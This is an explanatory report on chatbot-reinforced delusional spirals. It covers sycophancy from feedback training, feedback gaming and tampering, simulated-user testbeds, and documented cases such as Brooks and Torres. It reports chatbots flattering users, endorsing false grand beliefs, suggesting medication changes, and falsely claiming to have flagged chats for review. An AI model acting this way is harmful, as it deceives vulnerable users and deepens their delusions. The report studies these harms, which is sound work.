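# Chatbot-Reinforced Delusional Spirals and the Users That Simulated Testbeds Must Represent

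## What are delusional spirals and simulated-user testbeds?

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a person and a chatbot reinforce each other's statements until the person is highly confident of something false. Press reports and lawsuits drew public attention to such exchanges in 2024 and 2025. A simulated-user testbed is a research setting in which a language model converses with programs that stand in for people, so that researchers can train or test the model without real users. The two subjects are connected because companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, and researchers want to know whether this training teaches a chatbot to exploit people. They mostly study this with simulated users, so they have to decide which simulated reactions to trust.

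### Delusions, psychosis and spirals

Psychiatrists use "delusion" more narrowly than most people do. The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that a person does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites this definition and adds that delusions differ in theme (persecution, grandeur, the belief that someone is in love with you), how firmly the person holds them, how much they govern behavior and how much distress they cause. Delusions about technology date back at least to 1919, when a paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one version through invisible wires running to the bed.

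The press mostly uses the term "AI psychosis". Psychosis is broader than delusions and also involves hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, studied 20 press accounts with colleagues. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis*, he suggested that the term may be a misnomer because the accounts gave evidence of delusions but not of the other hallmark symptoms. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, he also considers "AI-associated delusions" more neutral, because many researchers doubt that a chatbot can produce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable to them. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" for a similar reason, since the phrase refers to a symptom without implying a particular diagnosis.

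Morrin's observation about missing symptoms is weaker than the point about cause, because newspaper stories are a poor way to detect disordered thought. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) says that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, and that none has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. It draws on a typology by Flathers, Roux and Torous, in which a chatbot can be a catalyst (new symptoms in a healthy person), an amplifier (worse symptoms in a person already ill), a co-author of a harmful narrative, or the object of the delusion. Torous, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), called the catalyst role the truest form of AI psychosis and very hard to prove from media reports. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) keeps the older label "AI-induced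 psychosis", but only as a working construct that nobody has yet validated.

A "spiral" is the process by which the belief grows. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) defines this process mathematically. Let H be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0), and let its true value be 1. In each round, the user states an opinion sampled at random according to her current belief. The chatbot answers with a claim that bears on H, and she updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and picks whichever claim, true or false, most raises her confidence in the opinion she just stated. Otherwise, it reports a true fact chosen at random.

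The user is in a delusional spiral while her probability for H = 0 rises from round to round. The spiral is catastrophic if that probability reaches 1 − ε within a set number of rounds, where 1 − ε is the confidence at which she might act on the falsehood, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. Chandra and colleagues set ε at 1%. When she makes a doubtful remark, the chatbot responds with a confirming claim, which makes another doubtful remark more likely. This can happen even though the chatbot's rule is not designed to convince her that vaccines are dangerous.

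This is weaker than a delusion in the psychiatric sense. The user in the model reasons perfectly from what she believes the chatbot is doing, and enough honest evidence would correct her, whereas a delusion by definition persists despite such evidence. It is often unclear which description fits a reported case. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people in these cases had delusion-like beliefs below the threshold for any diagnosis.

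### How approval becomes a training signal

Companies build a chatbot in two broad stages, first training a language model to predict text and then adjusting it using people's judgments of its replies. The second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare replies to the same prompt and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning the rule that maps the conversation so far to the next reply. A feedback provider is anyone whose ratings or continued use supplies the training signal.

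End users can also provide feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a developer gathers users' conversations with the current policy and selects those rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The developer trains the policy toward the first kind and away from the second, releases the result and starts again. This appeals to companies because the ratings are free, satisfied users use the product more, and the chatbot can adapt to each person's tastes.

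A thumbs up records approval, and people approve of things that do them no good. Suppose a hundred users each assert something false, and sixty would reward a reply that agrees while forty would reward one that corrects them. Training that measures replies only by approval would then favor agreement. Sycophancy is the resulting tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own interest. Writers on chatbots and delusions also apply the word to emotional mirroring and the elaboration of a user's ideas, a stretch that Augustin and colleagues criticize. Elaboration goes beyond agreement because the chatbot adds new material to the user's theory.

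The incentive this training creates for sycophancy is hard to dispute, but how much of the sycophancy in current chatbots comes from it is an open empirical question. Chandra and colleagues treat sycophancy as the natural outcome of human feedback, since users often rate agreeable replies well and spend more time with agreeable chatbots. Augustin and colleagues call the same account a hypothesis, and Williams and colleagues note that some of the tendency may already be present in the text the model first learned from.

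### What the policy knows about its judge

Training can teach a model to exploit the weaknesses of paid annotators, but only with tricks that work on annotators on average, because the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge a reply. By contrast, a user who rates a reply also wrote the messages before it, and those messages may reveal the user's job, mood, opinions and whom they trust. Some products also keep a memory of earlier conversations.

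Suppose a hundred users each bring the chatbot a grand and mistaken theory. Ninety-eight would approve of a sober correction, and the other two would approve only of applause. A policy that cannot distinguish the two groups gets 98 approvals by correcting everyone and 2 by applauding everyone, so training favors correction. A policy that can identify the two users from what they write gets all 100 approvals by applauding them and correcting the rest. Williams and colleagues set out to test whether training actually finds such a strategy. They expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users, except for annotators who hold the conversations themselves and so reveal the same kind of information.

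They use "gameable" for a user whose positive feedback a chatbot can win by harmful means. The term covers more than gullible users. A user may simply enjoy having their biases confirmed, rate a reply before its harm appears, or not see what the chatbot did on their behalf. A few users may even deliberately reward harmful replies because they want more of them.

An exploit is a behavior that earns the policy high feedback without serving the user, and exploits differ in how they affect the user. Williams and colleagues describe a customer who asks a chatbot to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the customer cannot see, the chatbot reports that the booking went through, and the customer gives it a good rating. In this example of feedback gaming, the chatbot takes advantage of what the customer cannot observe but does not change what he wants.

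Feedback tampering changes the user's beliefs or preferences so that he gives more positive feedback later. For example, a writer might ask for blunt criticism and at first rate flattery poorly. Over several weeks, the chatbot persuades him that his critics envy him, and he comes to rate praise highly and correction poorly. Williams and colleagues draw on an earlier distinction by Everitt and colleagues between exploiting a flawed reward process and modifying it. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting influence, but grant that many cases can be described mathematically either way.

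A delusional spiral is hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. The first agreeable reply may only please a user who likes agreement, which is gaming. If by the fiftieth reply the user believes something new, and rates the chatbot by whether it shares that belief, the exchange has become tampering, though there may be no single message at which it changed.

### Simulated users and the problem of the filter

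The direct way to study this would be to release a chatbot, train it on real people's ratings over many rounds, and watch whom it harms. Williams and colleagues used user models instead, because repeatedly releasing the chatbot and collecting ratings would be expensive, and exposing people to a policy that might learn to encourage, for example, their drug use would be ethically doubtful. A user model is a program, often a language model given a written description of a character and a situation, that replies to the chatbot and rates it as that character would. Some user models are not language models. The Bayesian user of Chandra and colleagues, for example, consists of a probability and a rule for changing it.

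Some testbeds train a policy against simulated users, while others only evaluate a finished chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an evaluation in which Yeung and colleagues had simulated users voice increasingly delusional thoughts and scored how far different chatbots reinforced them. An unrealistic simulated user makes the scores in such an evaluation misleading, but it does more damage in training, because the policy adapts to whatever earns a high rating, including the user model's defects.

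A simulator artifact is a simulated user's response that no real person would give in the same situation and that a policy can exploit. Suppose a user model gives full marks to any reply containing the words "as you wisely observed", even when the rest is gibberish. A policy in training may well discover the phrase and repeat it endlessly. This would show a flaw in the user model and would not be evidence that real people share it.

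Researchers therefore apply plausibility filters, which are rules or judgments for discarding exploits that depend on user responses they think unrealistic. A harm filter, by contrast, removes a conversation from the training data because the chatbot's reply was bad, however believable the user was. Plausibility filters are seldom formal, and researchers often make a similar judgment earlier, when they choose the user model. In one of their settings, Williams and colleagues replaced the language model that played the user because they found it too unrealistic. They concede that the setting is still unrealistic in another way, because a simulated user who takes the harmful action then has a good experience of it. They claim that their simulated ratings are plausible for certain minorities of users, not that they represent users in general. They add that a small minority may be enough for the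 danger to arise.

That defense depends heavily on the word "plausible", as a hypothetical case shows. A researcher is training a policy against several thousand user models. One plays a retired engineer interested in number theory, who tells the chatbot he has found a quick way to factor very large numbers. The method does not work, but the chatbot replies that he has broken modern cryptography and that the world's banks are no longer safe. He thanks it warmly, gives it the highest rating and asks which government he should warn first. Further training makes the policy more likely to confirm such claims. When the researcher finds the exchange in the logs, she has to decide whether to discard it as unrealistic.

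If she discards it and such men exist, the testbed will lack the people the policy would harm, so the policy will pass a test it should fail. If she keeps it and nobody would react this way, she will report a danger that exists only in her simulator and may design safeguards against it.

Her decision also rests on several claims about people, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that a person might sincerely believe such a thing. Allan Brooks, whose case Chandra and colleagues cite, came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Another is that a person in that state rewards the chatbot for confirming the belief, when he might instead argue with it or never rate its replies. The simulated engineer was also convinced after a single reply, while a real one might need several hundred. Even if a real person would do everything the simulated engineer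 did, the decision still depends on how many such people are among the users whose ratings train the policy.

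## What happened in the reported cases?

Real people have done most of what the simulated engineer did, but the evidence about them varies in quality. A transcript records what each side wrote. An interview adds what the person remembers believing and doing. Lawyers write a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, to win the case, and they can quote genuine messages while leaving out others. Even a complete transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

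### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he died by suicide in February 2024, after intensive conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) counts his death among the cases behind public concern about AI and delusions, and quotes the chatbot as saying "please come home" in their final exchange. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that the chatbot had also dismissed a fear he expressed about dying. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* cites the lawsuit his mother filed against the company in 2024 as the source for its account.

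Neither work describes him as believing in a grand discovery or a conspiracy. His case involved attachment to a character and does not fit the definition of a delusional spiral. The chatbot's message "Please come home" does not establish what he believed, though it might suggest that he thought of the character as someone he could go to. The case matters here because a testbed that scored chatbots only on whether they spread false beliefs could give a good score to one that did him serious harm.

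### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using ChatGPT in early 2025 for office tasks. His conversations turned to simulation theory, the idea that people live inside a digital simulation. Within weeks, according to Chandra and colleagues, he believed he was in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it.

The chatbot supplied much of the detail. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* relays transcript passages that the New York Times had cited, in which ChatGPT told Torres he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he abandon friends and family and change his medication, and it called ketamine, an anesthetic also used recreationally, a "temporary pattern liberator". When he asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough, it said he could. Torres took more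 ketamine and cut ties with his family.

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the delusion as distributed between Torres and ChatGPT, because the picture of reality "as it really was" grew more elaborate through their exchanges. This describes the case better than saying ChatGPT simply agreed with Torres, since he brought the topic and ChatGPT gave him a role in it.

Torres eventually challenged the chatbot. It replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry," and claimed to have done the same to twelve other people. The claim about the twelve is probably as invented as the Breakers were, because a chatbot replying to one user ordinarily has no record of what it wrote to others. The apparent confession also gave Torres a new dramatic story just as he was doubting the old one. He survived the episode, but Chandra and colleagues report that he kept spiraling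 even after he came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy.

The chatbot's words are well documented in transcripts, but Torres's prior health is less well documented. Chandra and colleagues and *Hallucinating with AI* both state that he had no history of mental illness, but they rely on the same newspaper reporting, so they amount to one source. Chandra and colleagues also write that he "increased" his ketamine intake, which implies that he was already taking it. Ketamine can itself make the world feel unreal, so it is harder to tell how much of his belief came from the conversations.

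### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three in Cobourg, Ontario, had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. Milton reports that he used it for, among other things, emails, recipes, an urgent question about his dog and, after his marriage broke up in 2022, conversations about his feelings. On May 6, 2025, he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. That night he asked the chatbot what mathematicians are actually finding when they find more of its digits. The chatbot praised him for remarking that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. After 36 messages, it told him that he had "pierced the veil" and was articulating what some of the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper.

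Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and the chatbot replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had not finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Four old friends also encouraged him at this stage, responding enthusiastically to screenshots he sent them.

The theory, which the chatbot named "chronoarithmics", was that numbers acquire new properties as they change over time. Brooks, who named the chatbot Lawrence, was obsessed with the work within 48 hours. When it told him that applying the theory to cryptography would need more computing power, he upgraded from the free version to a paid plan. It soon claimed that the two of them had broken the codes that protect banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. On May 15, nine days after the question about pi, he wrote to the U.S. National Security Agency,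 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions. Two days later, the chatbot wrote that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". Brooks began looking for agents at his son's school and peeking through his curtains before he went out.

Brooks doubted the theory throughout. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write in *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”* that the chatbot reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. On May 13, he asked the chatbot whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". Some days later, he told it that it had become a "hype man". It answered "Guilty as charged, Captain," which comforted him for a moment. Brooks had noticed the flattery, but like Torres he carried on. This need not mean that he was unusually foolish.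 In the model of Chandra and colleagues, a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic can still spiral, though the knowledge makes it less likely.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots build stories with their users, finds that whenever Brooks wanted a reality check, ChatGPT introduced a new storyline. For example, when he wanted proof that the theory had practical uses, it ran simulations that appeared to show the two of them cracking industry-standard encryption. To someone without training in mathematics or programming, this would look like proof. Because he was using the chatbot to test its own claims, each test gave him more apparent support for his belief.

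By then, Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. His older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks told the chatbot that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur, and it wrote a long message that included a section on why Brooks did not have such delusions. It also offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Brooks started to play the matter down at home. In the third week, the chatbot claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space, and he emailed and phoned dozens of researchers about a message from aliens.

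None of them replied, and according to a report by WAER (2026), a public radio station, this silence gave him his first doubts. He finally stopped believing in the discovery with the help of Google's chatbot, Gemini, but only on his second attempt. The first time, he described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if it were viable, its author's mind would be operating at a level "almost unprecedented in human history". ChatGPT enthusiastically agreed. On May 24, he asked Gemini a neutral, hypothetical question about the odds that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%" and explained that ChatGPT was probably playing along with a story. He relayed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was fictional.

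A second chatbot is therefore not a dependable safeguard. Gemini gave an encouraging answer to a leading question and a correct one to a neutral question, and Brooks asked the neutral one only after his doubts had grown. Psychiatry defines a delusion as a belief that resists contrary evidence. Brooks kept his belief for almost three weeks despite his brother's warning and the silence of experts, but gave it up within an afternoon of argument. He was closer to the correctable user in the model of Chandra and colleagues than to a patient with a fixed delusion.

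ChatGPT kept making false statements after Brooks's belief had collapsed. When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found when he studied the whole exchange. The chatbot had no means of sending such a report, but its messages were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check whether it had added the feature. His reaction suggests that a person need not be ill or ignorant to believe what the chatbot told Brooks, at least about its own abilities.

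Brooks also wrote to OpenAI himself. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings. Milton quotes one reply that acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks told WAER that he had suicidal thoughts afterward and that the episode was the most traumatic event of his life. He is in therapy and says he had no earlier mental health problems.

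Brooks's case is the best documented because the full record survives. Nolan puts it at more than a million words, and Futurism at about three thousand pages. Both also report 300 hours of conversation, but that figure is less certain. Milton dates the exchange from May 6 to May 24, so 300 hours would mean almost sixteen hours a day while Brooks still had a job. The figure may include time when the chat was open but not in use. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages, and they classified 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery of Brooks for being unique.

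The timing makes it harder to generalize from his case. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually flattering update to the model only about a week before, and in April it had given ChatGPT the ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Remembered details give the policy more information about the person judging it, but they do not change the policy. Brooks was therefore not training the chatbot in the sense that matters for a testbed, although Milton writes that his use of this feature was "training" it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

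Brooks closely resembles the simulated engineer in what he believed and in wanting to warn governments, but the way he reached that point was much less similar. The engineer accepted the claim after one reply, whereas Brooks received extravagant praise on the first evening, repeatedly asked for reassurance, and took nine days to contact the authorities.

### Jacob Irwin and Stein-Erik Soelberg

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional, developed a belief much like Brooks's. *Fatal deception*, a paper that draws on the lawsuits, recounts his allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that he had invented a faster-than-light travel system, which he called ChronoDrive. The Wall Street Journal profiled him in July 2025, and its entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes him as a young man with autism who went to hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT led him to believe he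 had made a major scientific breakthrough. Unlike Brooks, Irwin was hospitalized, which suggests that clinicians saw a psychotic illness and not merely a mistaken conviction. However, the account of what the chatbot wrote rests more heavily on allegation.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. According to the police account in Fortune (2025), he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. Hawkinson (2025) reports that he had a history of mental health struggles. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which turns reported cases into scenarios for simulation, includes a man whose details match his. That man had earlier paranoia and delusions, and he called ChatGPT "Bobby". The chatbot affirmed his belief that his neighbors were spying on him and that his mother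 was plotting against him.

Soelberg posted about his use of ChatGPT on Instagram and YouTube (TechBriefly, 2025), so there is evidence of the conversations outside the lawsuit. The rest of the public account comes largely from the complaint by his mother's estate. According to the complaint, as summarized by Carrier Management (2025), he believed that he had made the chatbot conscious, that he had a "divine instrument system" implanted in his neck and brain, and that this was part of a divine mission. The estate's lawyers allege that ChatGPT kept him engaged for what appear to be hours at a time, magnified each new paranoid belief and recast the people closest to him as enemies.

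Posts that a user chose to publish are a poor sample of his conversations. He may have shared the replies that pleased him most and left out any that urged him to seek help. The posts can show that the chatbot affirmed a paranoid belief at least once, but not how often it did so or whether he would have harmed his mother anyway.

### What the lawsuits claim

The estate sued OpenAI and its largest financial backer, Microsoft, in a California state court on December 11, 2025, accusing OpenAI of product defects, negligence and wrongful death. According to Cyprus Mail (2025), the case is one of a small but growing number of such suits. The deaths are not in dispute, but the estate has to prove that the chatbot intensified Soelberg's delusions, directed them at his mother and so contributed to her death.

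A month earlier, plaintiffs had filed seven suits against OpenAI alleging psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, according to Jutla and colleagues. Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that same month. His lawyers claim that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and that Altman cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner. Brooks wants damages and changes to the product, including warnings about psychological dependency and automatic alerts to emergency contacts when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. He also wants an independent monitor to audit the company.

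In early March 2026, Milton reported that OpenAI had not yet filed a defense. The company called what happened to Brooks "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and promised to improve how ChatGPT recognizes distress. It had told Nolan the previous autumn that his conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. OpenAI did not concede in either statement that the product was defective.

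The transcript strongly supports Brooks's complaint that the chatbot flattered him and made false claims. It provides almost no evidence for the parts of the complaint about OpenAI's internal conduct, including what the company intended, what its tests had shown and whether longer testing would have caught the problem.

### The Human Line Project's count

The most commonly cited case count comes from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that runs a support group and campaigns for policy change through research and litigation. Étienne Brisson, a 26-year-old entrepreneur, founded it with a business partner after a member of his family came to believe he was in love with an AI and stopped eating and sleeping. Chandra and colleagues, citing 2025 press reports, say the organization has documented almost 300 cases. They separately cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths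 and five wrongful death suits.

The organization hears from people who come forward. Brisson found Brooks through a Reddit post, and others send messages on social media or join the group's online server. Some are relatives, and Milton notes that many of the women in the group want help for a man in their lives. The support group had 60 members within two months of Brisson contacting Brooks and more than 200 by January 2026. Membership is not a count of cases, since a member may be the wife or sister of the person affected.

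This way of collecting cases could undercount or overcount them. It misses anyone who is still in a spiral and sees nothing wrong, anyone too ashamed to write, and most people who have never heard of the group. It may also include people whose illness had little to do with a chatbot, because a report from a user or relative is not a psychiatric assessment. In October 2025, Nolan cited researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported instances. The gap between that number and the Human Line Project's almost 300 reflects how each group looked for cases more than any disagreement about how many exist. The Human Line Project's figure shows that there are more than a handful of cases, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing who didn't report.

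The project also has a stake in the issue, as does Brooks, who has worked for it full time since the end of 2025 while suing OpenAI. This is a reason to give his later recollections somewhat less weight than the transcript, which predates both the job and the lawsuit.

### What the cases share and where they differ

Almost everyone in these accounts first used a chatbot for ordinary tasks. Torres used one for office work, Brooks for recipes and emails, and Tom Millar, a former correctional officer whom Milton interviewed, for help with a workers' compensation claim. Milton summarizes an argument by researchers at King's College London that help with everyday tasks builds trust, which users then carry over to personal or philosophical questions. This explanation is plausible, but ordinary first use cannot by itself identify a person at risk, because most people who use chatbots start the same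 way and never spiral.

In each well-described case, the belief built up over many messages, though the speed varied. Brooks was obsessed within two days and free of the belief within three weeks. Joe Alary, another member of the support group, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he thought would lead him to a unified theory of physics. CBS News interviewed a man named Nicholls, who spent six months on a therapeutic chatbot after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI.

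Several of these episodes ended when the person got information from outside the conversation. Programmers Alary had hired found that his files contained meaningless code. Nicholls learned about Brooks from a television segment. James, another man in WAER's report, was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognized himself. This evidence is biased, however, because people who never found a way out are less likely to give interviews. Families had also supplied outside information, often early, but it did not always help. Brooks hid his work from his brother, and Torres cut his family off.

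The users' psychiatric histories vary widely. Torres and Brooks reported none. Millar had post-traumatic stress disorder, and Soelberg had a history of mental health struggles. Alex Taylor, 35, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and he died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. He had a serious psychiatric illness, but the accounts disagree about which. Nolan lists bipolar disorder, schizoaffective disorder and Asperger's syndrome. Jutla and colleagues list schizophrenia, and *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* lists bipolar disorder and schizophrenia for a case that appears to be his. Reports that a user had no psychiatric history also deserve caution, since secondary accounts differ this much about a man with known diagnoses.

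Jutla and colleagues point out that a person without a formal psychiatric history may still have had a vulnerability that nobody had recognized or reported. Researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine suspect that people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Jutla and colleagues add that other factors, such as potent cannabis, can worsen psychosis. Brooks did smoke cannabis compulsively, with the chatbot's encouragement. But Milton's account places this in the third week, long after Brooks had written to the security agencies, so it is unlikely to explain how the belief began.

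They may be right, but a testbed that gave extreme beliefs only to simulated users with a psychiatric diagnosis would still leave out someone like Brooks. He was raising three children and kept his job throughout the episode, and nothing in his known history would have led a researcher to label him vulnerable.

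## What do the chat logs show about how these users behaved?

Moore and colleagues collected and analyzed chat logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. These logs are the fullest record of how people in a spiral write to a chatbot.

### Whose conversations these are

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt psychologically harmed by a chatbot to upload their chat logs. The Human Line Project passed on more logs, relatives supplied some, and journalists referred some participants. Some of these people had already appeared in prominent news stories, so the logs and the press cases are not independent evidence.

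Everyone in the sample had come to regard the experience as harmful, or had a relative who did, so the sample, like the Human Line Project, misses people who are still convinced. The researchers also excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not parse, and logs without signs of delusion. The remaining logs all contain delusions because of how they were selected. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, and Moore and colleagues warn against using their results to tell delusional logs from ordinary ones.

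One user's log has 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while the smallest has 125. To keep the largest logs from dominating, the researchers calculated each rate separately for every user and then averaged the results. Among messages where they could identify the model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5, so the logs mostly show how people behaved with one company's models.

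Journalists had independently confirmed some of the events the logs describe. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026). These interviewees overlap with the people who supplied logs, and Moore and colleagues report that the interviews and logs agree.

### What the codes count

A code is a yes-or-no label for a single message, such as "the user expresses romantic interest in the chatbot". The team drew up 53 codes while reading the logs and reduced them to 28. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. Most codes needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, while codes about harm and a few others needed at least 9.

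To check these labels, team members coded 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Agreement between Gemini and the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .566, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at .613 on a related measure.

Gemini's errors were mostly false positives. It flagged 299 of the 560 messages, and the human majority confirmed 183 of those. It missed 8. Half of the 560 were chosen because Gemini had already flagged them, so the randomly chosen half is a better guide to the rates. In that half, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The published rates are therefore more likely too high than too low.

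The table gives the main rates and, for each code, how many of Gemini's matches the human majority confirmed. The checks used only 20 messages per code, so they are rough at best.

| Who | What the message does | Average share of that side's messages | Matches confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Expresses friendship or partnership with the chatbot | 21.6% | 5 of 12 |
| User | Implies that the chatbot has feelings or is conscious | 20.6% | 7 of 12 |
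| User | Treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User | Endorses an impossible or extremely implausible belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User | Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot | Praises, encourages or reassures | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot | Gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot | Claims an ability it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
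| Chatbot | Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot | Endorses an impossible or extremely implausible belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot | Claims or implies that it has feelings or is conscious | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot | Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Two summary figures are more widely repeated than these. The first is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. The paper's introduction puts this above 80%, but its results section and the summary by Moore and colleagues that accompanies the published version both give 70%, so this report uses 70%. A message counts as sycophantic if it matches any one of several codes, including praise and simple restatement. Saying "Great idea" or reassuring someone who is upset is enough. The figure therefore does not mean that the chatbot agreed with a falsehood in 70% of its messages.

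More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. This category includes talk of souls, awakening or telepathy, and questions that assume the chatbot has feelings. It also includes users' remarks about astrology, as a metaphysical theme, even though the code for endorsing a delusion excludes astrology as a common belief. The figures closest to the ordinary meaning of "delusion" are the 15.5% of user messages and 29.4% of chatbot messages that endorse something impossible or extremely implausible. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes the material as 19 conversations, but it was thousands of conversations from 19 people.

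### What the users do from turn to turn

About 85% of the users' messages do not state a delusional belief, even though the logs were chosen because they contain delusions. A simulated user who states one in every message would be quite unlike these people.

The researchers' short summaries of each log show how the conversations developed better than the rates do. Many users started with something ordinary, such as a screenplay, career advice or a question about physics, and then proposed an idea of their own. One brainstormed inventions, and the chatbot encouraged "Hair as Consciousness Antenna". Users then sought confirmation, sometimes in words that already assumed the answer. "There are others watching, aren't there," one wrote. Another asked the chatbot to list the powers currently in their body.

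The chatbot often supplied new material in its reply, which the user then elaborated. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, the chatbot proposed "Stillness Wave Theory", and the two developed it together. Another user became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and built spin-off theories while the chatbot made comparisons to geniuses. The evidence for this pattern comes from the summaries and quotations. No code counts proposals or requests for confirmation, so we don't know how often each step occurs.

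Some users also raised doubts. One tested their belief, as Brooks did, by bringing articles and acquaintances' opinions to a discussion of whether the chatbot was sentient. The chatbot dismissed these sources and persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger.

Several users returned to the chatbot for hundreds of conversations, and the dated logs span between 346 and 1,006 days. The median conversation had only 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Some users invented rituals to keep "their" chatbot the same from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot claimed that this had caused "emergent behavior". A testbed cannot reproduce this pattern if its simulated users bring nothing from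 earlier conversations, because what users carry over is part of the spiral.

The users' beliefs involved pseudoscientific theories in nine logs and AI sentience in nine, with some overlap. The simulated engineer's wish to warn a government is unusual even within this extreme group. Only two users felt a need to tell the authorities about their discoveries, and one of them decided to notify space agencies about a way to see into the future.

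It is harder to tell whether the user or the chatbot leads the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Both figures are relative to the average across all the logs, so part of the difference arises because romantic conversations contain a lot of romance on both sides. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a statistical model in which the influence of earlier messages accumulates and fades.

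The analyzed logs could also make users look more accepting than they were, because they leave out most of the replies that users rejected by regenerating them. When a ChatGPT user regenerates a reply, the export stores the old and new replies as separate branches. Moore and colleagues needed a single line of conversation, so they kept one branch.

### Long conversations and dangerous replies

For each code, the researchers estimated how many more messages followed a message with that code than followed a message without it at the same relative point in a conversation. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side declared romantic interest. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied sentience.

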